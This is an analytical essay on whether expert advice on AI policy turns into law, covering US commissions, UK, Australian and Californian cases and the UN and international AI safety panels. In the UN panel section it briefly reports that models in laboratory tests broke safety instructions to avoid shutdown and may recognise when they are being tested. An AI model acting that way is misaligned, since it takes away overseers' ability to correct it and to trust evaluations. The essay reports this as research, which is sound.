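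Tama (2013) later extended his data to January 2009 in *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009*. His article based on these data, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, argues that commissions bring about reform after crises "with surprising frequency" and that presidents can use them to gain power over government agencies. If so, some successful commissions recommended what the president already wanted.

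### Why adoption does not prove influence

None of these studies isolates the effect of the advice, because none includes data on what would have happened without it. Dudley and colleagues compare recommendations with one another. Their comparison can show which kinds ministers accepted more often, but not how many of the accepted measures ministers would have introduced anyway.

A recommendation can be counted as accepted even when something other than the CCC's advice prompted the change. In 2013 the CCC asked for support for poor households with electric heating. Ministers replied that they had already decided to change how they measured fuel poverty, in response to a separate independent review, and the researchers counted this as a partial acceptance. Ministers also accepted three long-standing recommendations on farming and tree planting after the 2016 Brexit vote, because leaving the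 European Union forced them to write a new agricultural policy. One interviewee from the CCC thought that without Brexit it would probably still be repeating them.

The NTSB's official adoption rate may also include changes that would have happened anyway. De Havilland Canada, for example, might have rewritten its manual after a crash that killed ten people even if no federal agency had asked. But the rate also misses changes made before any formal recommendation. The NTSB credits its work in 2025 with 356 "safety actions" by companies and others, some of which followed directly from talks with investigators. The CCC's staff likewise believed they had influenced ministers indirectly, by changing what campaigners, companies and the press thought.

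Crises make Tama's results especially hard to interpret because a crisis can lead to both a commission and a reform. Congress might have reorganised the intelligence agencies after September 2001 even without a commission. The proposal for a national intelligence director dated back at least to 1971, and the commission's vice-chairman had endorsed it before the inquiry began. Tama tried to address this problem with case studies of whether reforms would have happened without the commissions, and he concluded that some probably would not have. The case studies are better evidence than the scores, but they still depend on people's judgement of what would have happened without a commission.

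Comparing similar crises with and without an inquiry can't reliably show whether inquiries lead to reform, because governments don't appoint them at random. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010) found that short-term efforts to avoid blame strongly influenced UK decisions about whether to appoint one. Crises with an inquiry therefore probably differ in how much public anger ministers face, and that anger could produce reform even without an inquiry.

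### What the predictors imply for advice on AI risk

If these patterns carry over to AI, a safety institute that shows a developer how to bypass one of its model's safeguards should usually get a fix. Like the NTSB's advice about the lock ring, the request is narrow and addressed to one company, and both sides can test the result. A panel that asks several ministries to prepare for a loss of control over AI is in a position more like the CCC's and should expect many partial or evasive answers.

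Tama's results suggest that an AI commission would have a modest effect if a legislature created it with a wide mandate before anything had gone wrong. Such a commission could still prepare detailed proposals for use after a serious incident, as Hart-Rudman did, but its members would have to keep promoting them after it dissolved. A standing panel can repeat its advice in its next report, although the evidence that repetition works comes mainly from one small set of UK replies.

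Relying on a crisis to prompt reform is also more dangerous in AI than in aviation. One plane crash can lead to a rule that prevents the next, but if the first serious AI accident were a catastrophe, reform would come too late for its victims. Smaller incidents are a better opportunity, if advisers have specific measures ready when they happen.

Advisers on AI also have to decide whether to include deadlines and numerical limits, which were associated with lower acceptance of the CCC's advice on emissions. Suppose a vague request for "adequate testing" has a 50% chance of acceptance and would reduce a risk by 1 unit if accepted, while a request for a named test by a fixed date has a 20% chance and would reduce it by 5. The specific request would reduce the risk by 1 unit on average and the vague one by 0.5, but an adviser who judged success by the acceptance rate would choose the vague one.

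## National advice on AI and whether it became law

Advisers on AI choose how specific to be, when to publish, and whether to recommend promoting AI or restraining it. A government can promote AI by paying for research, training staff or removing rules that get in the way. It can restrain AI by making developers test their models or giving officials the power to shut one down. Companies lobby for promotion because they gain from it, while restraint costs them money. If sceptics are right that governments take only the advice that suits them, advice to promote AI should become law more often than advice to restrain it.

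National records mostly fit this pattern. California is a large exception, and the pattern has more than one explanation.

### A commission that drafted its own legislation

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the defence act it passed in 2018. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, its task was to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. Ethics and the risks of military use were a secondary part of the mandate.

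Simonite (2021), in *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech*, reported for Wired that members of Congress nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Senior executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle also sat on it while their companies competed for Pentagon contracts.

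In March 2020, NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) announced that the commission would publish proposals every quarter, as soon as it was confident in them. The report explained that the President had just sent Congress his budget request and that Congress was starting work on policy and spending bills for the 2021 fiscal year. Advice published with the final report a year later would have missed those bills.

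The commission also designed its requests to fit the budget process. Most of its defence proposals moved money within the existing total, so committees did not have to find more, but its civilian proposals needed larger budgets. An appendix provided legislative language for members of Congress to use.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) mainly sought to get its recommendations into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. The 2021 act was the 60th in 60 years, according to the American Institute of Physics, and Congress passed it over President Trump's veto. A proposal included in such a bill can become law without winning a separate majority. While the bill was still pending, NSCAI representatives told a congressional committee that it contained some of their recommendations.

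The commission published its 756-page final report in March 2021, with draft bills for Congress and draft executive orders for the President. It then had about six months left. Defense Daily reported that its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, said commissioners would concentrate on getting specific proposals into the next defence act. The commission closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced a private successor, with Bajraktari as its chief executive, which could continue the kind of campaigning that Tama found helpful to commissions.

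### Nineteen recommendations or 190 laws

Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, counted 19 of its recommendations in the 2021 defence act. Simonite gives the same number and also attributes it to the commission. Neither reports how many recommendations the commission had made by then, so this count doesn't give an adoption rate.

At least one of the 19 seems to have been adopted only in part. In March 2020 the commission wanted the director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which promoted military use of AI, to report directly to the Secretary of Defense. The act had the director report to the deputy secretary instead. This was slightly less than the commission had asked for, unless it had lowered its request in the meantime.

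The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an item in an AI newsletter, credits Wired with the claim that "over 190 laws" had taken up the recommendations in 2021 alone. Simonite's Wired article gives the figure as 19 recommendations and never mentions 190. That many federal laws would also be impossible, because Congress numbers its public laws in order, and the defence act that President Biden signed on 27 December 2021 was the 81st since that January. Somebody probably turned 19 recommendations into 190 laws by mistake.

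Rigler also told The Batch that the State Department formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns. But the department had notified Congress of its plan for the bureau in June 2019, a month before the commission delivered its initial report. The commission therefore did not originate the plan, though it may have helped advance it.

After the commission closed, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to respond to its advice, a requirement that most temporary commissions lack. *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, reproduced in the ETO AGORA database of AI laws, required him to report annually for two years to the congressional defence committees on every recommendation that concerned his department. He had to give a timeline, a plan and the extra resources needed for each one he meant to carry out, and explain why he thought any others inadvisable or infeasible.

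The Secretary also had to identify recommendations that the department was "already implementing through a separate line of effort", and justify that conclusion. This came close to requiring the department to say which changes it would have made without the advice, which few laws requiring a response to advice do. Someone would still have needed to check the answers, because a department can claim to be doing something already to avoid doing more. Section 247 did not require the answers to be published, and the commission no longer existed to assess them.

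Congress left out some of what the commission wanted. One expert quoted by CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, called the 2022 act a solid first step but wanted stronger measures on recruitment and research infrastructure. The commission's final report also led to a proposal for a White House council on technology competitiveness, which was still a bill in June 2022, according to C4ISRNET's *Lawmakers propose technology competitiveness council to champion US innovation* (2022).

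The commission did propose some restraints. It recommended full-time senior officials for "responsible AI" in the armed services and security agencies, and formal assessments of the privacy and civil liberties risks from AI systems that involve people in the United States. Both proposals were still under consideration in November 2021. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, supported some of these ideas but complained that the commission had not recommended comprehensive privacy legislation or any concrete rights for people harmed by AI. The lack of such restraints in law therefore partly reflects what the commission chose to recommend.

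Meredith Whittaker, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, called the commission "extraordinarily conflicted" and warned that its proposals could bring the technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Bajraktari replied that most commissioners came from outside the industry and that the group had consulted hundreds of companies and academics. Two commissioners, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, abstained on two chapters of the final report because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

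### The National AI Advisory Committee's list of successes

The same 2021 defence act contained the National AI Initiative Act, which provided for a standing National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) to advise the President. The committee first met in May 2022, and its first annual report, a year later, set out 14 objectives and 24 actions. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI with over 100 requirements for federal agencies. Afterwards, the committee began counting its successes.

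A NAIAC summary sheet lists eight of the committee's recommendations under the heading "Impact". NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) more cautiously describes White House actions that "correspond" with its advice. A table in the report prints seven of the eight beside the relevant clauses of the order, so readers can judge how closely they match. It omits the recommendation on partnerships to build models for science, energy and national security.

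| What the committee recommended in May 2023 | What the executive order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A senior chief AI officer in federal agencies | Required each agency to designate one | Close |
| An Emerging Technology Council to coordinate technology policy | Created a White House council for AI alone | Partial |
| A pilot in which at least three agencies use NIST's guidelines on AI risk and report within a year | Called on a range of agencies to adopt the guidelines | Partial |
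| A large national research resource, with computing power and data | Launched a pilot | Partial |
| Lower immigration barriers for technology workers, with visa caps and green card quotas cited as obstacles | Told the Homeland Security Secretary to review and modernise immigration routes for experts | Loose |
| A degree-granting academy for government technologists, career fields and training | Told officials to identify hiring priorities and faster ways to recruit | Loose |
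| A multilateral research institute and full funding for two State Department offices | Told the Secretary of State and others to lead work on an international framework | Loose |

Only the chief AI officers closely match what was recommended. The loose matches, such as the academy, cover the same subject as the recommendation but leave out the specific request. The committee's list is therefore a generous account of how much advice was adopted, like the UK government's claim to be "acting or partially acting" on all the Climate Change Committee's advice, though here the account comes from the adviser rather than the government.

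The research resource also shows how several bodies can take credit for one decision. NSCAI proposed a task force and a pilot in March 2020. Congress created the task force, which recommended building the resource. NAIAC then endorsed the task force's plan, and Biden's order launched the pilot. The order credits the task force but does not mention NAIAC. All three bodies could truthfully list the pilot as advice the government followed, so adding up their lists would count it three times.

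The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recorded which rules were still in force, but did not examine who had inspired them. GAO's July 2025 list of requirements still included one that agencies have a chief AI officer, although Trump had rescinded Biden's order in January. The White House AI Council was not among the ten oversight and advisory groups that GAO identified.

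The committee's most specific success outlasted the order that created it. It is hard to tell how much the committee contributed to that success, because Trump had already ordered agencies in December 2020 to name officials responsible for the proper use of AI.

GAO's own advice had less effect. In December 2023 it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, most of which had failed to list their uses of AI completely and accurately or to meet other requirements. Ten agencies agreed and only two objected to a recommendation. By July 2025 the agencies had carried out four of the 35, or 11%. GAO was asking them to do what laws and executive orders already required, which suggests even a binding rule doesn't ensure officials will act on related advice.

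### Advisers closed, idle and replaced

The National AI Advisory Committee still exists in law, but it seems to be dormant. In July 2026, NIST's page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* listed no scheduled meetings and directed readers to email for a list of current members. The page still included a call for nominations and suggested that members might be asked for advice on topics in Trump's AI Action Plan.

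Committees without that protection have done worse. In February 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, closed an advisory committee that had begun studying the responsible use of AI only months earlier. In a letter to members, quoted in The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump’s Executive Order*, the agency cited an order to find and close "unnecessary" committees.

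An executive order by President Biden required the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board. The board began in April 2024 with 22 members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In November 2024 the department published a framework, prepared with the board, that set out voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and within days the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The board ended despite its prominent industry members, and its voluntary framework left no legal requirements in place.

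By November 2026 Trump wanted advice on AI risks again. The White House told the Associated Press that he had commissioned a report from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He had re-established the council in January 2025, and its members include David Sacks, his chief AI adviser until earlier in 2026. Trump requested the report after asking companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

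Trump picked this council's members, so its report might carry more weight with him than one from a committee that Biden's officials chose. For the same reason, if he followed the report, that would be weaker evidence of outside influence. Because the council advises the President, he must report to Congress on how he will respond to its public recommendations. That duty could be useful if the council recommends restraints that Trump has so far rejected.

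### The UK's action plan and its missing bill

In July 2024 the UK's new Labour government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, how the country could gain more from AI. His AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, made 50 recommendations, and ministers promised the same day to take all of them forward. A year later the government reported that it had met 38 of them (76%), according to *AI Report Card Update!* (Davé, 2026), a summary by a lawyer at the London firm Lewis Silkin.

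The government scored the progress itself, so the 76% is more comparable to Meta's figures for its Oversight Board than to Dudley's study of climate advice. Some of the progress was substantial, however. Davé reports that AI systems now help with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service.

The government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. The regulatory proposals Davé describes were meant to promote AI. One was for "sandboxes", in which companies can try out products that existing rules hinder. Another was for copyright rules on the use of texts and data for AI training to be at least as competitive as the EU's. No work had been done on the copyright reform, which faced well-organised opposition from musicians, writers and publishers who were strongly against letting developers use their work without permission. Because these proposals were promotional, their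 results don't show that advice to restrain AI does badly.

The plan never included restrictions on AI developers, but Labour had promised some elsewhere. Its 2024 election manifesto proposed binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's legislative programme, repeated the idea. In May 2024, the House of Commons science committee had urged the next government to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments and existing regulators were not enough. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had taken a bill for a new AI authority through the House of Lords that spring, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the election.

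Ministers said they would consult on legislation, but by February 2026 they had published no bill. Davé's firm blames a "Washington effect", in which American caution about regulation made other governments reluctant to act. The government's AI update of September 2026 did not list a bill for frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

British ministers carried out most of Clifford's growth plan but did not fulfil their own promise to regulate. This contrast is weaker evidence of advisers' influence than it seems, because departments could carry out most of his recommendations with existing powers, whereas a bill needs parliamentary time and agreement across the government. It is fairer to compare the bill with the copyright reform, which also had not happened and would probably have required legislation too.

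### Australia's abandoned guardrails

Australia's government received conflicting expert advice on regulating AI. In early 2024 it appointed a temporary AI expert group to advise on "guardrails", or safety rules, for high-risk uses. That September the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing before release, human oversight and record-keeping. He sought views on whether to add them to existing laws or write a new AI act. In November a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law.

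Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails until reviews had shown where existing law fell short. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and left the guardrails out, though it promised an AI safety institute.

The Australian case would count as a failure for the expert group and a success for the Productivity Commission, although neither had any power over the government. Both bodies were expert and independent, so those qualities cannot explain the difference. The change of minister may explain part of it, as may the fact that a pause required nothing of companies or Parliament.

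### California, where advice to restrain AI became law

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. On the same day he announced that a group of experts would help the state develop better rules. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the work.

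Their report of June 2025 favoured transparency over detailed control of how companies build models. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also argued for independent evaluations.

Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, before the legislature, which at first covered whistleblower protection and a public computing project called CalCompute. In July 2025, after the experts reported, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill's opening findings cite the expert group. Newsom signed the bill that September. The timing, the citation and the similar content make this the clearest case of expert advice on restraining AI helping to shape a binding law.

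The comparison with SB 1047 makes the experts' contribution look different. The table also includes recommendations from a second panel, which reported in November 2026.

| Measure | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Expert report, June 2025 | SB 53, signed 2025 | Second panel, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Required | More transparency | Required | State standards that companies must follow |
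| Incident reports to the state | Within 72 hours | Recommended | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 48 hours for critical incidents |
| Whistleblower protection | Required | Recommended | Required | Extend to contractors and former employees |
| Independent checks | Annual audits | Recommended | Disclosure of any outside evaluation, but no duty to have one | Mandatory, by licensed auditors |
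| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models | Not a main recommendation | Not required | Developers must prove they can, and the state can order it |

The legislature had passed most of SB 53's main ideas, often in a stricter form, a year before the experts wrote about them, so it was the governor who needed persuading. The experts' report probably mattered most because it described a lighter version that he could sign after rejecting the stricter one, and gave him an independent source to cite in support. Even if the report served as political cover, it was cover for passing a law, whereas the ethics-washing argument predicts that such advice will be used to avoid one.

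Legislators took longer to act on the experts' advice on outside evaluation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws build up a supply of auditors, but in November 2026 mandatory audits were still only a recommendation.

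### The shutdown proposal of November 2026

Newsom appointed the second panel in September 2026, after AI agents carried out cyberattacks on governments, banks and companies. Its four members were Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under Biden; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute; Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University; and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. They reported on 18 November.

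The best-known proposal is a "kill switch", which would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI system they considered dangerous if the company refused to contain it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes several others. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or skill. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies, so that auditors would not rely on the companies they judge for their next contract. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

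Another recommendation would let the government limit the use of AI to design more advanced AI, and would require developers to disclose how much computing power they devote to this work. The panel considered only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or harm to children.

Newsom had partly chosen the panel's headline topic in advance. His executive order asked the panel to explore how companies and the state could make sure that dangerous models could be shut down, according to Random Lengths News. The panel could have called a state shutdown power unworkable, but it could hardly have ignored the subject. Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, presented the recommendations during a visit to Washington and contrasted them with Trump's reliance on companies.

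None of this was law in early December 2026. Legislators could not propose new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Wiener has won a seat in Congress and pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

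Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 expert group and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, spoke for the company. His move shows how small the pool of advisers on frontier AI is and how easily people pass between advising governments and working for the companies their advice concerns, though it does not discredit the group's earlier report.

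### What the convenors wanted beforehand

Governments adopted advice to promote AI more often than other advice, but they had usually asked for it. Congress told the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to find ways to advance AI, and the UK government asked Matt Clifford for ways to benefit from it. A government's existing wish to promote AI could explain both the advice it received and the laws it passed.

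In both California and Australia, policy followed what politicians wanted more closely than what advisers recommended, so California is less of an exception than it seems. Newsom had rejected one safety bill but promised to work on another, and by 2026 he was asking for ways to shut models down. In Australia, the guardrails advanced under a minister who wanted them and stopped after he left.

Organised opposition explains some cases that cannot be explained by whether a recommendation promotes or restrains AI. The UK's copyright reform would have promoted AI, but it threatened the income of people who knew how to campaign, and it stalled. The requirement to appoint chief AI officers imposed a duty on government, but it lost no company money, and it survived a change of president. An adviser could therefore better predict what will happen to a recommendation by asking who would lose from it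 than by asking whether it promotes or restrains AI. This hypothesis fits the cases, but there are too few of them to establish it.

Within those limits, the advisers seem to have changed some laws. NSCAI's quarterly schedule and draft text probably saved busy legislative staff work, and so got certain provisions into the 2021 act that would otherwise have waited a year or been dropped. California's first expert group helped turn a vetoed bill into one the governor would sign. The advisers affected the timing and content of these laws, and both effects depended on a legislature that was already willing to act.

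Becerra's first year as governor will be a better test, since he did not appoint the panel whose advice he inherits. He has already endorsed shutdown powers and incident reporting, and he supported money for CalCompute during his campaign, so laws on those subjects would be weak evidence of the panel's influence. He has made no similar promise about state-assigned auditors or limits on using AI to design AI. Developers would oppose both, and if either becomes law in a form close to the panel's proposal, the case that its advice made a difference will be much stronger.

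## International panels on AI and what governments did with their advice

California's expert groups advised a state that could legislate, but there is no international legislature to act on a global AI panel's advice. The two standing panels don't recommend policies. Their supporters hope governments will find it easier to act, separately or together, once they agree on the facts. Governments have nominated experts, sent delegations and praised the results, but have rarely credited a decision to the panels' findings.

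### Seven recommendations from the UN advisory body

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, came out on 19 September 2024 and made seven recommendations. The body decided not to propose an international AI agency for the time being, so all seven concerned study, discussion, coordination or funding.

| Recommendation | What came of it | What governments changed or dropped | Funding |
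|---|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | The UN scientific panel, created in August 2025 | Quarterly research digests became optional "thematic briefs" | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in July 2026 | Once a year, for up to two days | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations |
| AI standards exchange | A public database of AI standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency | Governments only called on standards bodies to cooperate | No dedicated money known |
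| Capacity development network | No network under the 2025 resolution | UN agencies received encouragement to use the panel's work when they help countries build skills | Agencies' existing resources |
| Global fund for AI | Still a proposal in July 2026 | No decision by then | None by then |
| Global AI data framework | A UN working group on data governance | Talks took the place of a framework | No dedicated money known |
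| AI office in the UN Secretariat | The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, from January 2025 | An existing technology office with a remit wider than AI | Part of the wider office |

Only the panel and the dialogue closely resemble what the advisory body proposed, so by a strict count governments followed two of its seven recommendations. Including the database, the working group and the office as partial successes raises the count to five. The network and the fund have produced the least, and they would have done the most to move skills and money to poorer countries.

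The final report may have had little influence on even the two clear successes, because member states committed to both in the Global Digital Compact only three days after the report came out. The advisory body could still have influenced them through its interim report, published the previous December.

No decision had yet been made on the fund when the dialogue opened. Donmez (2026) reported in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* that General Assembly President Annalena Baerbock expected work on the fund to continue in the session beginning that September and thought it too early to discuss figures.

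The UN's technology office coordinates the secretariat of the UN's AI panel, with staff from other agencies in supporting roles. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that member states had been unwilling to let the office run the secretariat and wanted to draw on experts from across the UN instead.

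### The vote on the UN panel's members

The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote. The resolution limits the panel's 40 members to synthesising and analysing existing research, so they have no mandate to test models. It also excludes military AI and policy prescriptions from their work.

The United States objected six months later, when the Assembly met to appoint the members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence" and requested a recorded vote. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

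The US delegation also complained that the selection had not been transparent and said it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, the Inquirer reported. UN agencies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places.

The vote is an imperfect measure of support. Seventy-two of the 193 member states neither voted nor formally abstained. Ukraine abstained although it supported the panel, because it suspected that the Russian member had a conflict of interest. Voting for the list of members also did not commit a state to act on what the panel would write.

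The American objection matters more than the lopsided vote suggests, because the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. A panel can inform 117 supportive governments and still have little effect on how companies build the most capable models. Two American scientists sit on the panel despite the objection, because members serve in a personal capacity.

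Governments also disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Oweke says developing countries wanted some way for governments to guide its administration and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any route for political influence. The resolution left the working rules vague. All sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms.

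### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July after about three months of work. Its members concluded that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Some models may also recognise when researchers are testing them, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

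The panel warned that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, models had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Developers decide which risks are serious enough to hold back a model, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

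The members described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Governments need evidence to make good decisions, but it may be too late to act by the time they have it.

The panel also said it did not yet know whether AI would raise productivity across whole economies, or how much AI increases the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic. It had catalogued more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, but found little evidence about which work. That lack of evidence could limit the report's usefulness to ministers as much as the ban on prescribing policy, because the panel could not have confidently told them what to do even without the ban.

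The members came close to giving advice in places. They suggested that new national and regional safety institutes "may help" countries build capacity, and they used the same words about the global fund. They also called a UN platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. A minister can agree with all of this without acting on it, because none of it specifies a government, a date or a sum of money.

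Critics doubt that the UN scientific panel can stay out of politics by not making recommendations. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is already a political choice. He points out that the panel warns about the concentration of AI in a few firms while encouraging poorer countries to adopt AI, which could make them more dependent on those firms.

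The Secretary-General, António Guterres, could be blunter. At the launch, he told governments "Do not wait" and added, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations transcript, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

### The Geneva dialogue

Five days later governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel was to present its findings. More than 4,000 people took part, and 170 countries sent representatives. The dialogue had no power to adopt rules, and its two co-chairs were to write a summary.

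Governments and other participants had different priorities during the preparations. Organisations and individuals had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. A government that mainly wants computing power and trained staff may accept every warning in the panel's report and still put its effort into getting those instead of acting on the warnings.

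Some of the people running the process did not want to wait for it. Baerbock urged governments and companies to protect children from AI without waiting for the next dialogue or for all 193 member states to agree. Guterres called for a child safety pledge. Rein Tammsaar, a co-chair, called the risks "very real" but said governments should not stop innovation.

The panel's first full report is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of that meeting have a stronger mandate than their predecessors, because the UN General Assembly has told them to consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings on priority areas". The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends using the panel's work to guide those consultations. Any agreement will feed into a review of the Global Digital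 Compact in the Assembly session that starts in September 2027. Governments can use the same review to decide whether the panel continues.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel and began outside the UN. Countries at the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed to support a shared summary of the science on advanced AI, and the British government commissioned it. Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN panel, leads the work. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

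About 30 countries, along with the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), nominated experts to comment on the first full report. The writers kept the final say over the text. They summarise evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how well the known safeguards work, and leave policy choices to governments, so countries that disagree about regulation can still take part.

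The international report's influence is easiest to trace through other advisers. California's first expert group drew on it, among many other sources, in its own 2025 report. The international report is therefore one step further removed from the state's frontier AI law than the group's report is, and it would be hard to show that any clause of the law depended on it.

In Europe, the international report influenced policy partly through two people who worked on it. Bengio and Daniel Privitera, the report's lead writer, also helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Because the two men brought the same knowledge to both documents, the code might have looked much the same without the report.

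There is less evidence that the report influenced companies' own safety frameworks. Sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, days after the interim report came out, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023. No developer is known to have credited the report for a particular threshold or safeguard.

The UN panel repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report, including for the evidence dilemma and the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The two reports also share a leading scientist and some of their evidence, so when they agree, a government should not treat them as two independent findings.

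### Comparison with the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the model people most often have in mind for an international AI panel. It also avoids prescribing policy. It differs mainly in who controls the text and how long the text takes to produce.

| | IPCC | UN scientific panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the working rules | Member governments | Not specified in the resolution | The organisers and writers |
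| Who approves the summary | Member governments | The panel | The writers, after outside comments |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | One year | About one year |

Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has approved a sentence about the causes of warming will find it awkward to dispute that sentence in later negotiations. Neither AI report has this advantage, so the United States, for example, can say it never agreed to anything in the UN panel's report.

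Approval also lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014 they removed charts from a summary on reducing emissions because the charts grouped countries' emissions by income, which could have affected negotiations about who should cut most. The material stayed in the longer report, which fewer politicians read. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

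Governments that approve a report's summary are not obliged to act on it. In 2015, governments asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming, and in October 2018 they approved its summary. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from formally "welcoming" the report.

The IPCC's six-year reporting cycle would be too slow for AI. The UN panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks AI can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. If that continued, the tasks would become three to eight times as long between two annual reports, and more than a thousand times as long over six years even at the slower rate. The trend may not last, but a report that took six years would still describe systems that nobody used any more.

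Publishing quickly also leaves less time for review. The IPCC's long cycles allow extensive review of its drafts, whereas the UN panel produced its first report in about three months and describes it as preliminary. The panel's thematic briefs, which can appear between annual reports, receive even less scrutiny. A serious mistake in one of them would give governments that oppose the panel a reason to dismiss the rest of its work.

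### Two readings of the record

Supporters of scientific panels can point to the IPCC, which published its first assessment in 1990, two years before governments adopted the UN climate convention. Its 2018 report on 1.5°C had a more specific effect in Britain, where it led ministers to ask the Climate Change Committee (CCC) whether the country should tighten its long-term target. The committee recommended net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made that law in June 2019. Protests and public opinion were also pushing for stronger action, but ministers explicitly made the request in response to the IPCC report.

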